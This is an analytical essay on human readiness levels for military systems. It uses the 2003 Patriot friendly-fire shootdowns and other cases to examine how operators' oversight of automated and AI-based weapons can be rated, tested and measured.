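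Britain's defence ministry, as quoted by The Register (2004), blamed a "system error" linked to a failure of the aircraft's IFF. It also described the American troops as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions, and without equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. The system had labelled the aircraft a threat, and the crew apparently had no friendly signal to contradict that label and little else to check it against.

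Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode, but it would not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. They apparently wanted a second look before each engagement. On 2 April this precaution contributed to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley reconstructs the sequence as follows:

1. Electromagnetic interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
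2. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the units to prepare for an engagement.
3. The batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. He either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot in the rush.
4. The interceptor turned on its own seeker near the predicted target, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F/A-18.

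The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. The tactical director had not decided to fire, and nobody had decided, in the ordinary sense of the word, to shoot at an aircraft.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement after launch, although the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The board's case has some merit, since operators can abort a missile in flight. But the tactical director first had to realise that his own order had launched the missile. The recommendation comes close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

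Hawley doesn't say how long either engagement lasted, but he does say that engagements with ballistic missiles are often too short for crews to wait for permission from the Air Force. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, asked researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The phrase suggests how the job felt to those responsible for it, though Vane was complaining about vigilance, not measuring time.

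The Pentagon also commissioned a study from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense. According to the board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005), the study was to assess Patriot's doctrine, training and personnel management as well as its equipment, and to explain every friendly-fire incident. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports a third incident besides the two shootdowns, in which Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the fighter bombed the radar in response.

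The board still called Patriot a "substantial success", because it had apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. But Hawley counted eleven Patriot engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded in a public summary of its classified report that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor combat identification and a failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

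### Why the veto was weak

The crews had the formal authority to stop an engagement, but they met the other conditions for a legitimate decision-maker less well. Their information came mainly from the system they were supposed to check, and they had little time to look elsewhere. Their training added to the problem, according to an Army briefing given within months of the war and cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). For twelve years the Army had trained the officers who control Patriot's engagements to focus on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". The briefing also called for better ways to talk to aircraft directly.

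Hawley describes training built around "rote drills", a phrase from the Army's own inquiry. Crews qualified by following procedures correctly and had little practice at recognising when the system had made a mistake. The Army also expected them to trust the system without question, which limited their freedom to overrule it. A soldier who stopped an engagement would have gone against both the training and the attitude of commanders. In Hawley's view, an inadequately trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system".

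He is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army and it had ignored him. He wrote this account fourteen years after the shootdowns, and much of it consists of conversations that only he reports. On the main points, however, the Army's briefing and the Defense Science Board's findings support him.

The first change after the second shootdown came from the Air Force, which denied Patriot units any authority to engage without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot units launched no more missiles in that campaign, and Hawley considers it lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles either. The Air Force still held the authority in 2017. The Army added oversight to the chain of command for engagements, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army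 accepted that Patriot could be wrong.

He was much less satisfied with the rest. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved soldiers out of hands-on jobs before they became proficient. In tests of software upgrades, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script. Hawley doubts that training can solve the whole problem, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within moments. He says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for that job.

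### Where each fault should have appeared

Nobody rated either weapon on the HRL scale during its development. The levels in this table are later judgments, based on the draft standard and made with knowledge of what went wrong.

| Fault | Level at which it should have appeared | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger: no definition of "man-portable", incomplete analysis of the gunner's functions | HRL 3 | The team must base its requirements on users' tasks and needs |
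| Stinger: identification, ranging and aiming too difficult | HRL 4 or 5 | People try these tasks on mock-ups and then on prototypes |
| Stinger: most serving gunners below the required level | HRL 6 | Test participants must represent the intended users |
| Patriot: automatic mode unsuited to mixed airspace | HRL 2 or 3 | Analysts compare the system with earlier ones, here Safeguard |
| Patriot: few ways to intervene in automatic mode | HRL 4 | The team works out how operators can override the automation |
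| Patriot: friendly aircraft classified as missiles | HRL 6 or 7 | Tests cover rare events, then the real operating environment |
| Patriot: an order to get ready launches a missile | HRL 6 at best, otherwise HRL 9 | Commanders improvised the standby procedure during the war |
| Patriot: rote training and inexperienced crews | HRL 8, and again at HRL 9 | Crews validate the system before fielding, and specialists monitor it afterwards |

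The early work on Patriot pointed to the problem, and the Army's first guidance against automatic mode reflected it. This supports the early entries for Patriot, which may look generous because Hawley admits that human factors specialists advise designers better once a prototype exists. The failure came later, when the Army changed how it used the system. If the Army had rated the defence against ballistic missiles from HRL 1, as with the pilot's helmet display, someone would have had to reconsider automatic mode from the beginning.

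A realistic test should have revealed misclassified aircraft, but only if it included friendly aircraft that the system might misclassify. Two years after the shootdowns, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion requires simulators that load the system with realistic numbers and types of targets, "including friendly aircraft". A team that tested crews only against ballistic missiles could have accurately reported excellent performance on that task.

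The standby procedure is harder for any staged scale to catch. Commanders introduced it after the Tornado was lost, and it contributed to White's death ten days later. The specialists who monitor a system at HRL 9 would have had to notice the procedure, understand how it interacted with automatic mode, and warn the battalion within those ten days. A thorough test at HRL 6 might have found the underlying fault earlier by checking whether crews understood that changing a launcher's status could fire it, but only if someone had first thought of combining the status change with automatic mode.

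The rating also would not have fallen as the crews lost experience, so Patriot could have stayed at HRL 9 throughout the 1990s while the Army cut training. The monitoring that HRL 9 requires might have produced a worrying report, but a commander who looked only at the rating would have seen no change.

### Whether a rating would have changed the outcome

See's claim about the Stinger is plausible. The Army had a required kill probability, so an expert at HRL 6 could have compared it with what typical gunners achieved. The institute's researchers also thought the program could have found the faults early. But their own demonstration came late. Nelson and colleagues relied on Redeye tests from 1980, two years after the Army authorised production of the Stinger. Somebody would have had to run such tests several years sooner. That was probably feasible because the Redeye was the older weapon,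 and the HRL questions would have given the program a reason to do it.

The same argument is harder to make for Patriot, because people already knew about the problem. The Defense Science Board wrote that the problem behind the friendly-fire incidents was "not exactly a surprise". In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. Hawley says that the Army had research, its own experience in the Gulf War, and later operational tests in which similar incidents occurred. A human readiness level may not help a program that ignores all of that evidence.

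According to Hawley, this happens because program offices measure themselves mainly by schedule and funding. Most serious evaluation happens just before a formal milestone, when the design is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money to go back. He says Patriot's development went forward with too many unresolved issues for this reason. Promisel and colleagues describe a similar case, the Multiple Launch Rocket System, an artillery weapon that the Army developed on an accelerated schedule without two of the usual phases. In March 1983, general officers reviewing the system noted certain deficiencies but authorised full production. The Army had only just decided to develop a training device for the soldiers who maintained the launcher, and expected delivery two years later.

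Advocates of the scale can reply, with some force, that a visible rating makes this kind of acceptance harder. Before 2003, Hawley's warning was confined to an unpublished paper and a series of conversations, which a program manager could easily miss or forget. An HRL would appear beside the TRL in the program's reviews. Suppose an expert had rated Patriot's automatic mode at HRL 4 in 1992, after its use in war had brought it to TRL 9. The five-level gap would have put the program in the highest category of risk, and anyone who approved the mode for further use would have had to do so with that risk on record.

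Reporting a system's performance helps only if the figure includes the performance that matters. In tests of the Black Hawk helicopter, which Promisel and colleagues also studied, the scoring rules allowed evaluators to leave out failures that soldiers had caused. The evaluators had figures for both cases, and the helicopter averaged 3.32 hours between failures without the soldiers' errors and 2.32 hours with them, against a requirement of 4.

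Patriot also had a visible requirement, "positive human control". Hawley says the military required this of such systems for about twenty years without ever clearly defining it, and that officials declared the requirement met if somebody was at the console. An HRL could be declared met on similarly weak evidence. A team could measure how fast crews confirm a ballistic missile, find the results satisfactory and advance to the next level. To expose the fault of 2003, the team would have had to show crews a friendly aircraft that Patriot had labelled as a missile, and require them to stop the launch in a stated share of cases.

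Even a strict rating would have left commanders with a hard choice. Hawley supports high automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because human operators could not keep up. An officer who expected such a salvo might reasonably have left Patriot in automatic mode despite a low HRL, accepting some danger to friendly aircraft to protect the troops below. But the officer would have known from the rating that the crew's veto offered little protection, and might therefore have kept friendly aircraft out of the area or switched modes when no missiles were expected.

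## Extending human readiness to systems that use AI

Patriot followed rules that its engineers had written, so a crew that had learned how it behaved could expect it to behave the same way until the next upgrade. Many newer military systems rely on machine learning. Engineers train a model on examples, such as thousands of labelled pictures of vehicles, until it can tell a tank from a bus. Nobody writes down the rule it uses, and the rule can change whenever the engineers train the model again.

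Testers have mostly concentrated on whether systems that use AI perform reliably by themselves. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, point out that how operators work with a system may also affect its performance. Two proposals from 2025 try to fill this gap with a "human readiness level", but one uses the term to rate the technology and the other to rate the people who will work with it.

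### Two exit criteria at every level

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) already mentions the human readiness standard in its chapter on human systems integration. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) adapts the scale in more detail. Holly Handley helped set up the group that defined the nine levels, and the paper keeps all of them but sets two exit criteria for each. The technical criterion covers the data and the model, including its accuracy. The social criterion covers the people, for example whether they can interpret the output, whether it is biased, and whether they trust it to the right degree. A system must meet both criteria to move up a level.

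Yalim and Handley blame several well-known failures on poor integration between people and software. One is COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, which became notorious for racial bias. Another is Tesla's Autopilot, which critics have linked to crashes where drivers relied on it too much. People may also make the opposite mistake and reject an accurate algorithm because its reasoning seems unclear or conflicts with their own judgment.

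Their worked example comes from a 2024 report on ship maintenance for the US Military Sealift Command. Engineers, technical staff and managers read large numbers of failure records and decide which repairs should come first. They interpret the records differently, depending on their experience, so a model would score the jobs to make the order more consistent and save work. The two criteria then apply as follows:

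| Level | Technical criterion | Social criterion |
|---|---|---|
| HRL 1 | Identify the maintenance records and failure reports the model needs | Study the roles of the staff, how they interpret records and how well they handle AI tools |
| HRL 2 | Collect, label and clean the records, and extract useful features from the text | Choose design guidelines for presenting the model's output |
| HRL 3 | Pick candidate models and plan experiments to compare them | Set requirements for telling staff how urgent a job is |
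| HRL 4 | Train and tune the model until it meets preset performance measures | Try parts of the task with staff and an early prototype |
| HRL 5 | Compare the model's output with experts' evaluations in a simulated environment | Have staff prioritise jobs in simulations with a realistic prototype |
| HRL 6 | Connect the model to the work-order system and verify that it functions there | Test staff on the connected system, from routine jobs to emergencies |
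| HRL 7 | Measure accuracy, false positives and false negatives on live records | Test staff on the final development system in live operations |
| HRL 8 | Set up monitoring, alerts for declining performance and a way to retrain the model | Test staff on the completed system across the full range of scenarios |
| HRL 9 | Audit the fielded system's performance and check it for bias | Review privacy, transparency and fairness |

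The example only illustrates the method. Yalim and Handley report no accuracy figure, no number of participants and no comparison with the old way of setting priorities, and they describe most of the tests as things a team could do. They nevertheless claim in their conclusion that the case "demonstrates concretely" how the levels bring the human and technical sides together. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that their evidence consists of case studies and theory. They want data on error rates, costs and trust over a system's life. The example shows that someone can write both kinds of criteria for each level, which is useful, but a program manager can't tell from it whether the extra work is worthwhile.

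One of the technical criteria also seems to conflict with the model's purpose. The maintenance staff need help because they interpret records differently, but at HRL 5 the team judges the model by whether it agrees with experts. If the experts disagree, the team has to decide whose judgment counts, and the model may reproduce one group's habits. A targeting model would have the same problem if its developers asked officers to label which people in a video were taking part in hostilities.

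The social criteria have a larger gap concerning the operator's authority. Yalim and Handley say that the process preserves human oversight, but their example names no test in which staff must spot a wrong ranking and reject it. A team could satisfy the criteria as described with staff who work through the model's list quickly and never change it. Yalim and Handley admit that the criteria are also hard to apply consistently, because there are no agreed measures for terms such as "appropriate interpretability". The criteria are expensive to meet because a program needs experts in both AI and human factors, and enough money to keep testing after the system enters service, which may be too much for a small organisation.

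### One number or two

Sandia National Laboratories had considered a similar idea years earlier. In *Incorporating Human Readiness Levels at Sandia National Laboratories*, See, Morris and colleagues (2018) asked staff about four ways of bringing the human into product development. One was a separate HRL scale. Another, "TRL+", would have added human criteria to each technology readiness level, and developers would have had to meet both the technical and the human criteria before moving up. Preliminary answers favoured one or the other of these two options. Critics of the separate scale expected engineers to see it as one more requirement on an already long list. Critics of TRL+ said technical and human readiness would probably not advance in parallel for every product, which would make it hard to assign human criteria to particular levels.

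Yalim and Handley start from the human scale and add technical criteria, but the same objection applies. Suppose a targeting model has passed its technical tests up to level 7, while its operators have only tried a mock-up of the display, at level 4. With separate ratings, the manager sees a gap of three levels, which the draft standard treats as a very high risk. With dual exit criteria, the system is at HRL 4, and the manager can't tell from the number whether the model or the display limits the rating. This is safer than reporting only the model's level 7, and a program could avoid losing this information by publishing the results for both criteria.

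### The human as "authority"

Yalim and Handley also claim that the scale already allows for intelligent machines, and describe the human's role there as "the authority rather than the user". They cite See and colleagues' 2018 paper for this. If correct, this would matter for weapons, because an authority decides what a system does, while a user may only operate it.

In their 2018 paper, See and colleagues don't discuss intelligent technology, and they use the word "authority" only in "milestone decision authority", a Pentagon term for the official who approves a program's move to the next stage. The draft of the standard, which HFES published in 2021, has no entry for artificial intelligence in its definitions. It defines the division of tasks between people and machines and allows that division to change over time, but it doesn't specify who must have final authority.

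The nearest wording is in a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory paper, *Human Factors in Discovery Phase of TRLs and HRLs*. In it, Jefferson and Baweja (2023) describe a human user working with "potentially intelligent" technologies in a field where the human "is typically the authority". They cite See and colleagues for the levels themselves, not for this description. Yalim and Handley don't list Jefferson and Baweja among their references, but the two papers share an almost identical sentence about the difficulty of fitting algorithms into people's work, with the same citation. The remark therefore probably came from Jefferson and Baweja and was attributed to the wrong source.

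The meaning also changed. For Jefferson and Baweja, the human is both the user and the authority, but this phrase describes the kind of workplace they have in mind and sets no requirement. "Authority" may mean expertise, since most of their paper explains how developers can learn from experienced staff before building anything.

Their checklist for this early stage is more useful than the phrase. A project manager, working with a human factors expert, has to say whether the user can monitor and control the risks, and whether the user knows when to trust the technology. The manager also has to say whether the planned division of tasks is appropriate, meaning that "humans are responsible for decisions that impact other humans". It would be hard to justify a "yes" to this for a weapon that chose its own human targets, and that would be clear long before anyone built a prototype. But the manager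 only has to tick a box, and might tick "yes" because the plan names a responsible officer, whether or not that officer will have time to decide anything.

### Readiness as the preparedness of people

The second proposal is written for military buyers. S. Tucker Browne is a US Air Force test pilot and program manager, and Mark Bailey heads a department at the National Intelligence University in Washington. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that TRLs miss much of what can go wrong with AI. A model can reach TRL 7 by working in an operational demonstration and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose five criteria, and a system should reach an acceptable standard on each before the military fields it. Four of them concern the system and the institution around it:

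- Alignment means that the system keeps to its commanders' intentions, the law and the rules of engagement. A loitering munition, for example, must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires.
- Justified confidence means that tests under varied conditions support trust in the system. Commanders have to decide whether an error rate of, say, 5% is tolerable, which depends on whether the system recommends something or controls a lethal weapon.
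- Governance means that somebody is accountable for the system, keeps track of its versions, monitors it in service and can shut it down.
- Data readiness means that the training and test data resemble the conditions of use. A drone's vision model that has seen only summer images would score low for winter operations.

The fifth criterion is human readiness, which Browne and Bailey define as the preparedness of operators, commanders and support staff. They compare it to a "Human Readiness Level", but they don't define nine human levels or cite the HFES standard. An evaluator would ask whether users know the system's limits and typical failures, whether the military has written procedures for using it, and whether its output is clear. The evaluator would also look at how command staff at headquarters use a planning tool's recommendations. Staff might follow them blindly or ignore them, and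 Browne and Bailey think that only training and proper integration will lead staff to treat them as one input among several.

Browne and Bailey suggest measuring some of this by counting how many operators have completed training, observing units in exercises, and certifying operators in a simulator where they must respond correctly to scenarios involving the AI. Surveys could show whether users know how accurate the system is. They accept that the assessment may still be subjective, particularly if it relies on interviews about how comfortable people feel with the system. The assessment also comes late, because people need the actual system or a good simulator to train on. Waiting until everyone is trained could delay a useful weapon, so they would require only that key personnel be trained and initial procedures written before first deployment, then raise the standard during early use.

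That compromise is risky because operators know least about the system's mistakes during early use. Not all of the suggested measures would have helped with Patriot, either. Its crews qualified by carrying out rote drills correctly, so the number of qualified operators would have looked fine in 2003. Exercises and simulator tests would have been more informative, but only if the system sometimes gave the crews a wrong answer.

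Browne and Bailey do ask whether people are "ready and empowered to intervene or shut it down", which is central to the operator's role. If people aren't, the system shouldn't count as fully ready. This question covers authority and the freedom to decide otherwise, two conditions of a legitimate decision-maker, but neither the HFES committee nor Browne and Bailey suggest measures for them. Browne and Bailey also haven't applied their framework to an actual system, so their case for its feasibility rests on the military's existing tools and training programs.

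### The same name for two ratings

The two meanings lead to different ratings, by different people, that go out of date for different reasons:

| | Yalim and Handley | Browne and Bailey |
|---|---|---|
| What is rated | The technology, including its AI model, and the human-centred work done on it | The preparedness of operators, commanders and support staff |
| By whom | Human factors and AI experts | Ideally an independent evaluation team |
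| When the rating lapses | After a significant update, or when users' roles or ways of working change | No stated rule; presumably when trained people leave or the system changes |

Suppose two battalions have the same targeting aid, but one has trained with it for six months and the other received it yesterday. The aid has the same HRL in both, because the standard does not rate the state of a particular crew. On Browne and Bailey's criterion, the first battalion might be ready and the second would not be. A well-drilled crew could also score highly on that criterion with a confusing display that should never have advanced beyond HRL 5, although the display would lower the score somewhat because Browne and Bailey include interface design.

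The two meanings are easy to confuse. An officer who hears that a weapon has reached "human readiness level 8" might assume that the troops are trained, and a contractor might offer training records as proof of a good design. Researchers are not settling on one meaning either. *Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review in the HFES journal *Human Factors*, uses "readiness" for the thinking and teamwork skills that people may need to work productively with AI. That meaning is much closer to Browne and Bailey's than to the one in the society's standard.

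Browne and Bailey's independent team would probably improve the HFES scale more than any other part of their proposal. They want outsiders to make the assessment because developers tend to be optimistic about their own work. The draft standard lets the experts who work on the design also rate it. Dual exit criteria require adding AI engineers to that group, which wouldn't make it more independent.

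### Why learned models are hard to rate

The nine levels assume that a design has settled by the end of HRL 6. But engineers may retrain a learned model long after that, and the display and controls will look the same.

Improving a model's accuracy doesn't guarantee that its operators will get better results. Suppose a model labels 100 vehicles in drone footage, 20 of them filmed at dusk. The old version gets ten labels wrong, all at dusk. The operators have learned to check every dusk image, so they catch all ten. After retraining, the model makes only five mistakes, but they are spread evenly across the footage. Operators who keep their old habit will catch one and miss four. The model's accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%, but the accuracy of the model and operators together has fallen from 100% to 96%. The update would do well on a technical criterion, so testers would discover the problem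 only by repeating the tests with people.

Yalim and Handley therefore want programs to repeat the assessment after every significant update. They would tie each rating to a particular version of the model by attaching a model card, a short document that describes that version's performance and limits. TRLs follow the same principle, since a new engine doesn't inherit the old rocket's rating, but engineers replace rocket engines far less often than they retrain models. If a contractor retrained a model every month and each round of operational tests took three months, the rating would always describe an older version.

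Much then depends on what counts as "significant", which Yalim and Handley concede is subjective, especially for systems that keep learning during use and so have no clear moment of update. A manager who faces months of new tests also has a reason to call a change minor. The model's performance may drift between assessments without anyone noticing. Browne and Bailey make the same point about governance, saying that a system that was ready when the military fielded it can later become "un-ready". They propose logging its performance in the field and reassessing it when a new kind of failure appears. This works well for a logistics tool, but with a weapon the first instance of a new failure may be a strike on the wrong target.

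A model can also become less reliable when nobody has changed it. Browne and Bailey describe target-recognition software that works in clear weather but fails in fog or against camouflage. At HRL 9 a system has to work across its operational envelope, so somebody must know the limits of that envelope. With a learned model these limits are often unclear, and a test team can only try the conditions it has thought of. Patriot's handwritten algorithms were also brittle, but an engineer could read the rules and work out how they would treat a returning aircraft. This is seldom possible with a neural network of millions of parameters.

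Users also change. Browne and Bailey note that people may trust automation blindly or reject its advice, depending on how the military presents it to them and what feedback they get. An operator who has seen a model give 500 correct answers may check the next one less carefully, even though the software and display have not changed. Yalim and Handley list complacency among operators of mature systems as something their checkpoints may miss. Specialists monitoring the system at HRL 9 could detect it if they looked for it, but a complacent crew makes few complaints, and its statistics show few irregularities until the model makes a serious mistake.

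Language models may be harder still. Their output is difficult to predict and sometimes includes invented facts, and their developers often keep the details secret, which makes transparency hard to assess. Yalim and Handley think the framework may need "fundamental rethinking" for such systems. Browne and Bailey are more confident that testing can deal with invented facts. They would hold back a model that produced them in 10% of trials until its developers had reduced the rate to an acceptable level, perhaps by connecting it to verified databases.

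### Work on a separate standard

Some newer scales for AI largely omit the operator. *RAIL* (2026) combines three earlier scales into a single AI readiness level, which a person or a language model can assign from a written description of a project. One of the three rates the specification, the maturity of the algorithm and the state of the data, none of which concerns the operator. A project description would also rarely show how operators behaved in tests.

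In August 2025, HFES instead announced plans for a separate standard on testing people and AI together. Under HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025), tests would span the human readiness levels, begin early in development and continue as the AI changes. A working group of twelve, set up in October 2024, has been preparing the outline. The standard would leave out privacy and the validation of the AI by itself, both of which Yalim and Handley include in their criteria. HFES's *Technical Standards* page lists no part on AI in the contents of the HRL standard's 2021 edition.

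The plan addresses the main omission in the maintenance example. Testers would have to examine whether people can achieve their goals with the system, whether its presence changes their performance in unintended ways, and whether they notice when the AI is wrong and react appropriately.

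## Measuring whether an operator is really deciding

An operator who approves a machine's recommendation presses the same button whether or not she has checked the target, so testers need other evidence. They can find out what she knows at that moment, how hard she is working and how long she takes. They can also give her wrong recommendations and count how many she approves.

### Freezing the simulation

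Mica Endsley, who later sat on the human readiness committee, devised the best-known test of situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The test team first lists the facts the operator's decisions depend on and turns them into questions. The operator then works through a simulated mission until the team pauses it without warning and blanks the screens. The operator answers the questions from memory, the team compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation, and the mission resumes.

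*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* says the questions should be clear, cover only what matters to the task, and have answers that are easy to mark right or wrong. For a Patriot crew, a perception question might be how many aircraft are nearby, and an understanding question might be which of them the system is about to engage. A projection question might be what a launcher will do if it goes to ready status, which the tactical director whose order launched a missile in April 2003 would probably have got wrong.

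The scenario also has to include some wrong labels, because the team marks answers against the truth in the simulation. An operator who only remembers the label on her display will be right whenever the label is correct.

SAGAT has a good record of detecting differences in situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, reports an analysis of 152 studies in which researchers expected one group or design to produce better awareness than another. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of them. In the 64 studies that used the method as intended, with real freezes, enough participants and separate analysis of each level or question, the figure was 94%. A team could therefore use SAGAT to choose between two displays, but these results don't show how many correct answers are enough for a person about to authorise a strike.

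The method is harder to use outside a simulator, because nobody can freeze a real battle. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a compromise used in an Army-style command exercise. At two set times a day, a questionnaire appeared on each staff member's monitor, and the exercise paused until they had answered. The organisers had to know in advance what would be happening at those times. With another method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), operators answer questions while they work, which takes some of their attention. In *Situation awareness measurement*, an earlier review of methods for military command and control, Salmon concluded that no valid and reliable technique had yet emerged for such settings.

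Good awareness also doesn't guarantee a good decision. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. An operator could answer every question correctly, notice that a vehicle looks like an ambulance, and still approve the strike because the system's recommendations have been right all week.

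### Effort and time

Workload ratings are easy to collect. On the NASA Task Load Index, operators rate the mental demand, physical demand and time pressure of a task, along with their own effort, frustration and success. A very high rating is a warning, since an operator who can barely keep up has no attention left for checking. A low rating is ambiguous, because the display may make checking easy or the operator may have stopped checking. The average for a whole watch could also hide the few minutes that mattered, particularly in a job that is uneventful nearly all the time.

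Designers may try to help by having the system explain its recommendations. Devitt cites research in which explanations sometimes increased mental load without improving decisions. A team that adds explanations should therefore measure workload again and check whether operators catch more mistakes.

Decision time is the interval between the recommendation and the operator's response. It becomes informative once the team knows how long a proper check takes. Suppose the operator has to open a second camera view and compare it with the first, which takes practised people at least eight seconds. If she approves after two seconds, she can't have made that check, but if she approves after twenty, she may have made it or may have been distracted. A log of which views she opened would help, as would a comparison of her times on sound and doubtful recommendations. If she takes two seconds over both,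 she probably isn't distinguishing between them.

### Counting the errors an operator catches

A more direct test includes recommendations that the team knows are wrong. Suppose two operators each see the same 120 recommendations to attack, and the machine is wrong about 20 of them.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations approved (of 100) | 98 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations approved (of 20) | 18 | 4 |
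| Right decisions (of 120) | 100 (83%) | 106 (88%) |
| Machine errors caught (of 20) | 2 (10%) | 16 (80%) |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.8 | 2.1 |

A and B have similar overall accuracy: A makes the right decision 98 + 2 = 100 times and B makes it 90 + 16 = 106 times. But somebody who approved all 120 without looking at the screen would also be right 100 times, so by this measure A adds nothing to the machine. The operators differ much more in the share of the machine's errors they catch, which is 2 of 20 for A and 16 of 20 for B.

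That share is incomplete by itself, because an operator could catch every error by rejecting everything. The last row of the table combines both kinds of decision. It comes from signal detection theory, which researchers first worked out for radar. The theory assumes that each recommendation leaves the operator with an impression of how sound it is. These impressions vary, following one bell curve for correct recommendations and another of the same width for wrong ones, and the correct ones look better on average. The operator approves anything that looks better than her own threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

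*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of correct recommendations that she approves, and *F* is the share of wrong ones that she approves. The function *z* converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. Half of the area lies below the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0, and 90% lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so *z*(0.9) is 1.28. The calculation is then:

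- Operator A: *z*(0.98) − *z*(0.90) = 2.05 − 1.28 = 0.77
- Operator B: *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.20) = 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12

The subtraction in *d′* removes the effect of the operator's threshold, because a more lenient operator approves more correct recommendations and more wrong ones. An operator who approves both at the same rate has a *d′* of zero, whatever that rate is.

Sensitivity matters when a commander decides what to do about A, because ordering her to be stricter would not be enough. If she raised her threshold until she caught 80% of the errors, as B does, and her sensitivity stayed at 0.77, she would approve only about 47 of the 100 correct recommendations. To tell correct recommendations from errors more reliably, she needs better information, or she needs to look at the information she already has.

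Overall accuracy can even rank A above B when B is the better supervisor. Suppose the machine improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, and both operators keep their habits. A would be right about 97% of the time and B about 90%, because there would be few errors for B to catch. Their *d′* values would not change.

B's caution also led her to reject ten correct recommendations. If those targets were incoming missiles, people may have died. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The formula for *d′* does not account for which mistake is worse. Somebody has to decide that separately, and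 the answer may be different for a missile defence battery than for a drone over a town.

Twenty errors are also a small sample. B's 16 catches are consistent with a long-run rate between about 56% and 94%. A's sensitivity depends on four rejections, two of them correct, and would drop to about 0.4 with one fewer catch. If a real machine made one mistake in a hundred, a team would need about 2,000 recommendations to see twenty mistakes, so in practice the team has to plant them.

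Planting many errors in a test can also inflate the operator's score. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who sees a mistake in every sixth recommendation soon learns to look for mistakes. In service she might go days without seeing one, so she may never do as well as she did in the test.

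### How often people follow bad advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, planted errors on a large scale. In their first experiment, 135 California undergraduates played the operator of an armed drone. On each of twelve trials, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which mark it had carried and how confident they were. A humanoid robot then gave its opinion, participants answered again, and finally they fired a missile or withdrew.

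The robot's advice was random, so it disagreed with participants half of the time, whether they were right or wrong. It had told them beforehand that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their decision about the missile went against their first identification in 61.9% of cases. They were right 72.1% of the time at first, but 53.8% of the time after the robot disagreed, which is little better than chance.

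A second experiment, run online with 423 Americans, gave a similar result. Participants changed their identification in 67.3% of cases when a virtual robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance made little difference, with participants changing their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. People who thought the robot more intelligent changed their identification more often, and on average they rated it as better at the task than themselves.

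The participants still used some judgment. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, and less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may be harder to talk into harming someone than out of it. They also suggest ways to reduce overtrust, such as making the operator think before she sees the machine's advice. That may help, but their participants had already chosen an answer and still changed it.

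These percentages are difficult to apply to a trained crew. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Once the mark had gone, the participants had no way to check the recommendation. A person with a fading memory of a picture may reasonably trust a partner that says it was built for the job, and nobody told the participants how often it had been wrong. The experiment does support the narrower claim that people who cannot verify a recommendation will often defer to it, even when they think lives are at stake.

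Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task whose answers people could usually check. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and practised five times. They then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, a human analyst or an AI algorithm offered a randomly right or wrong opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

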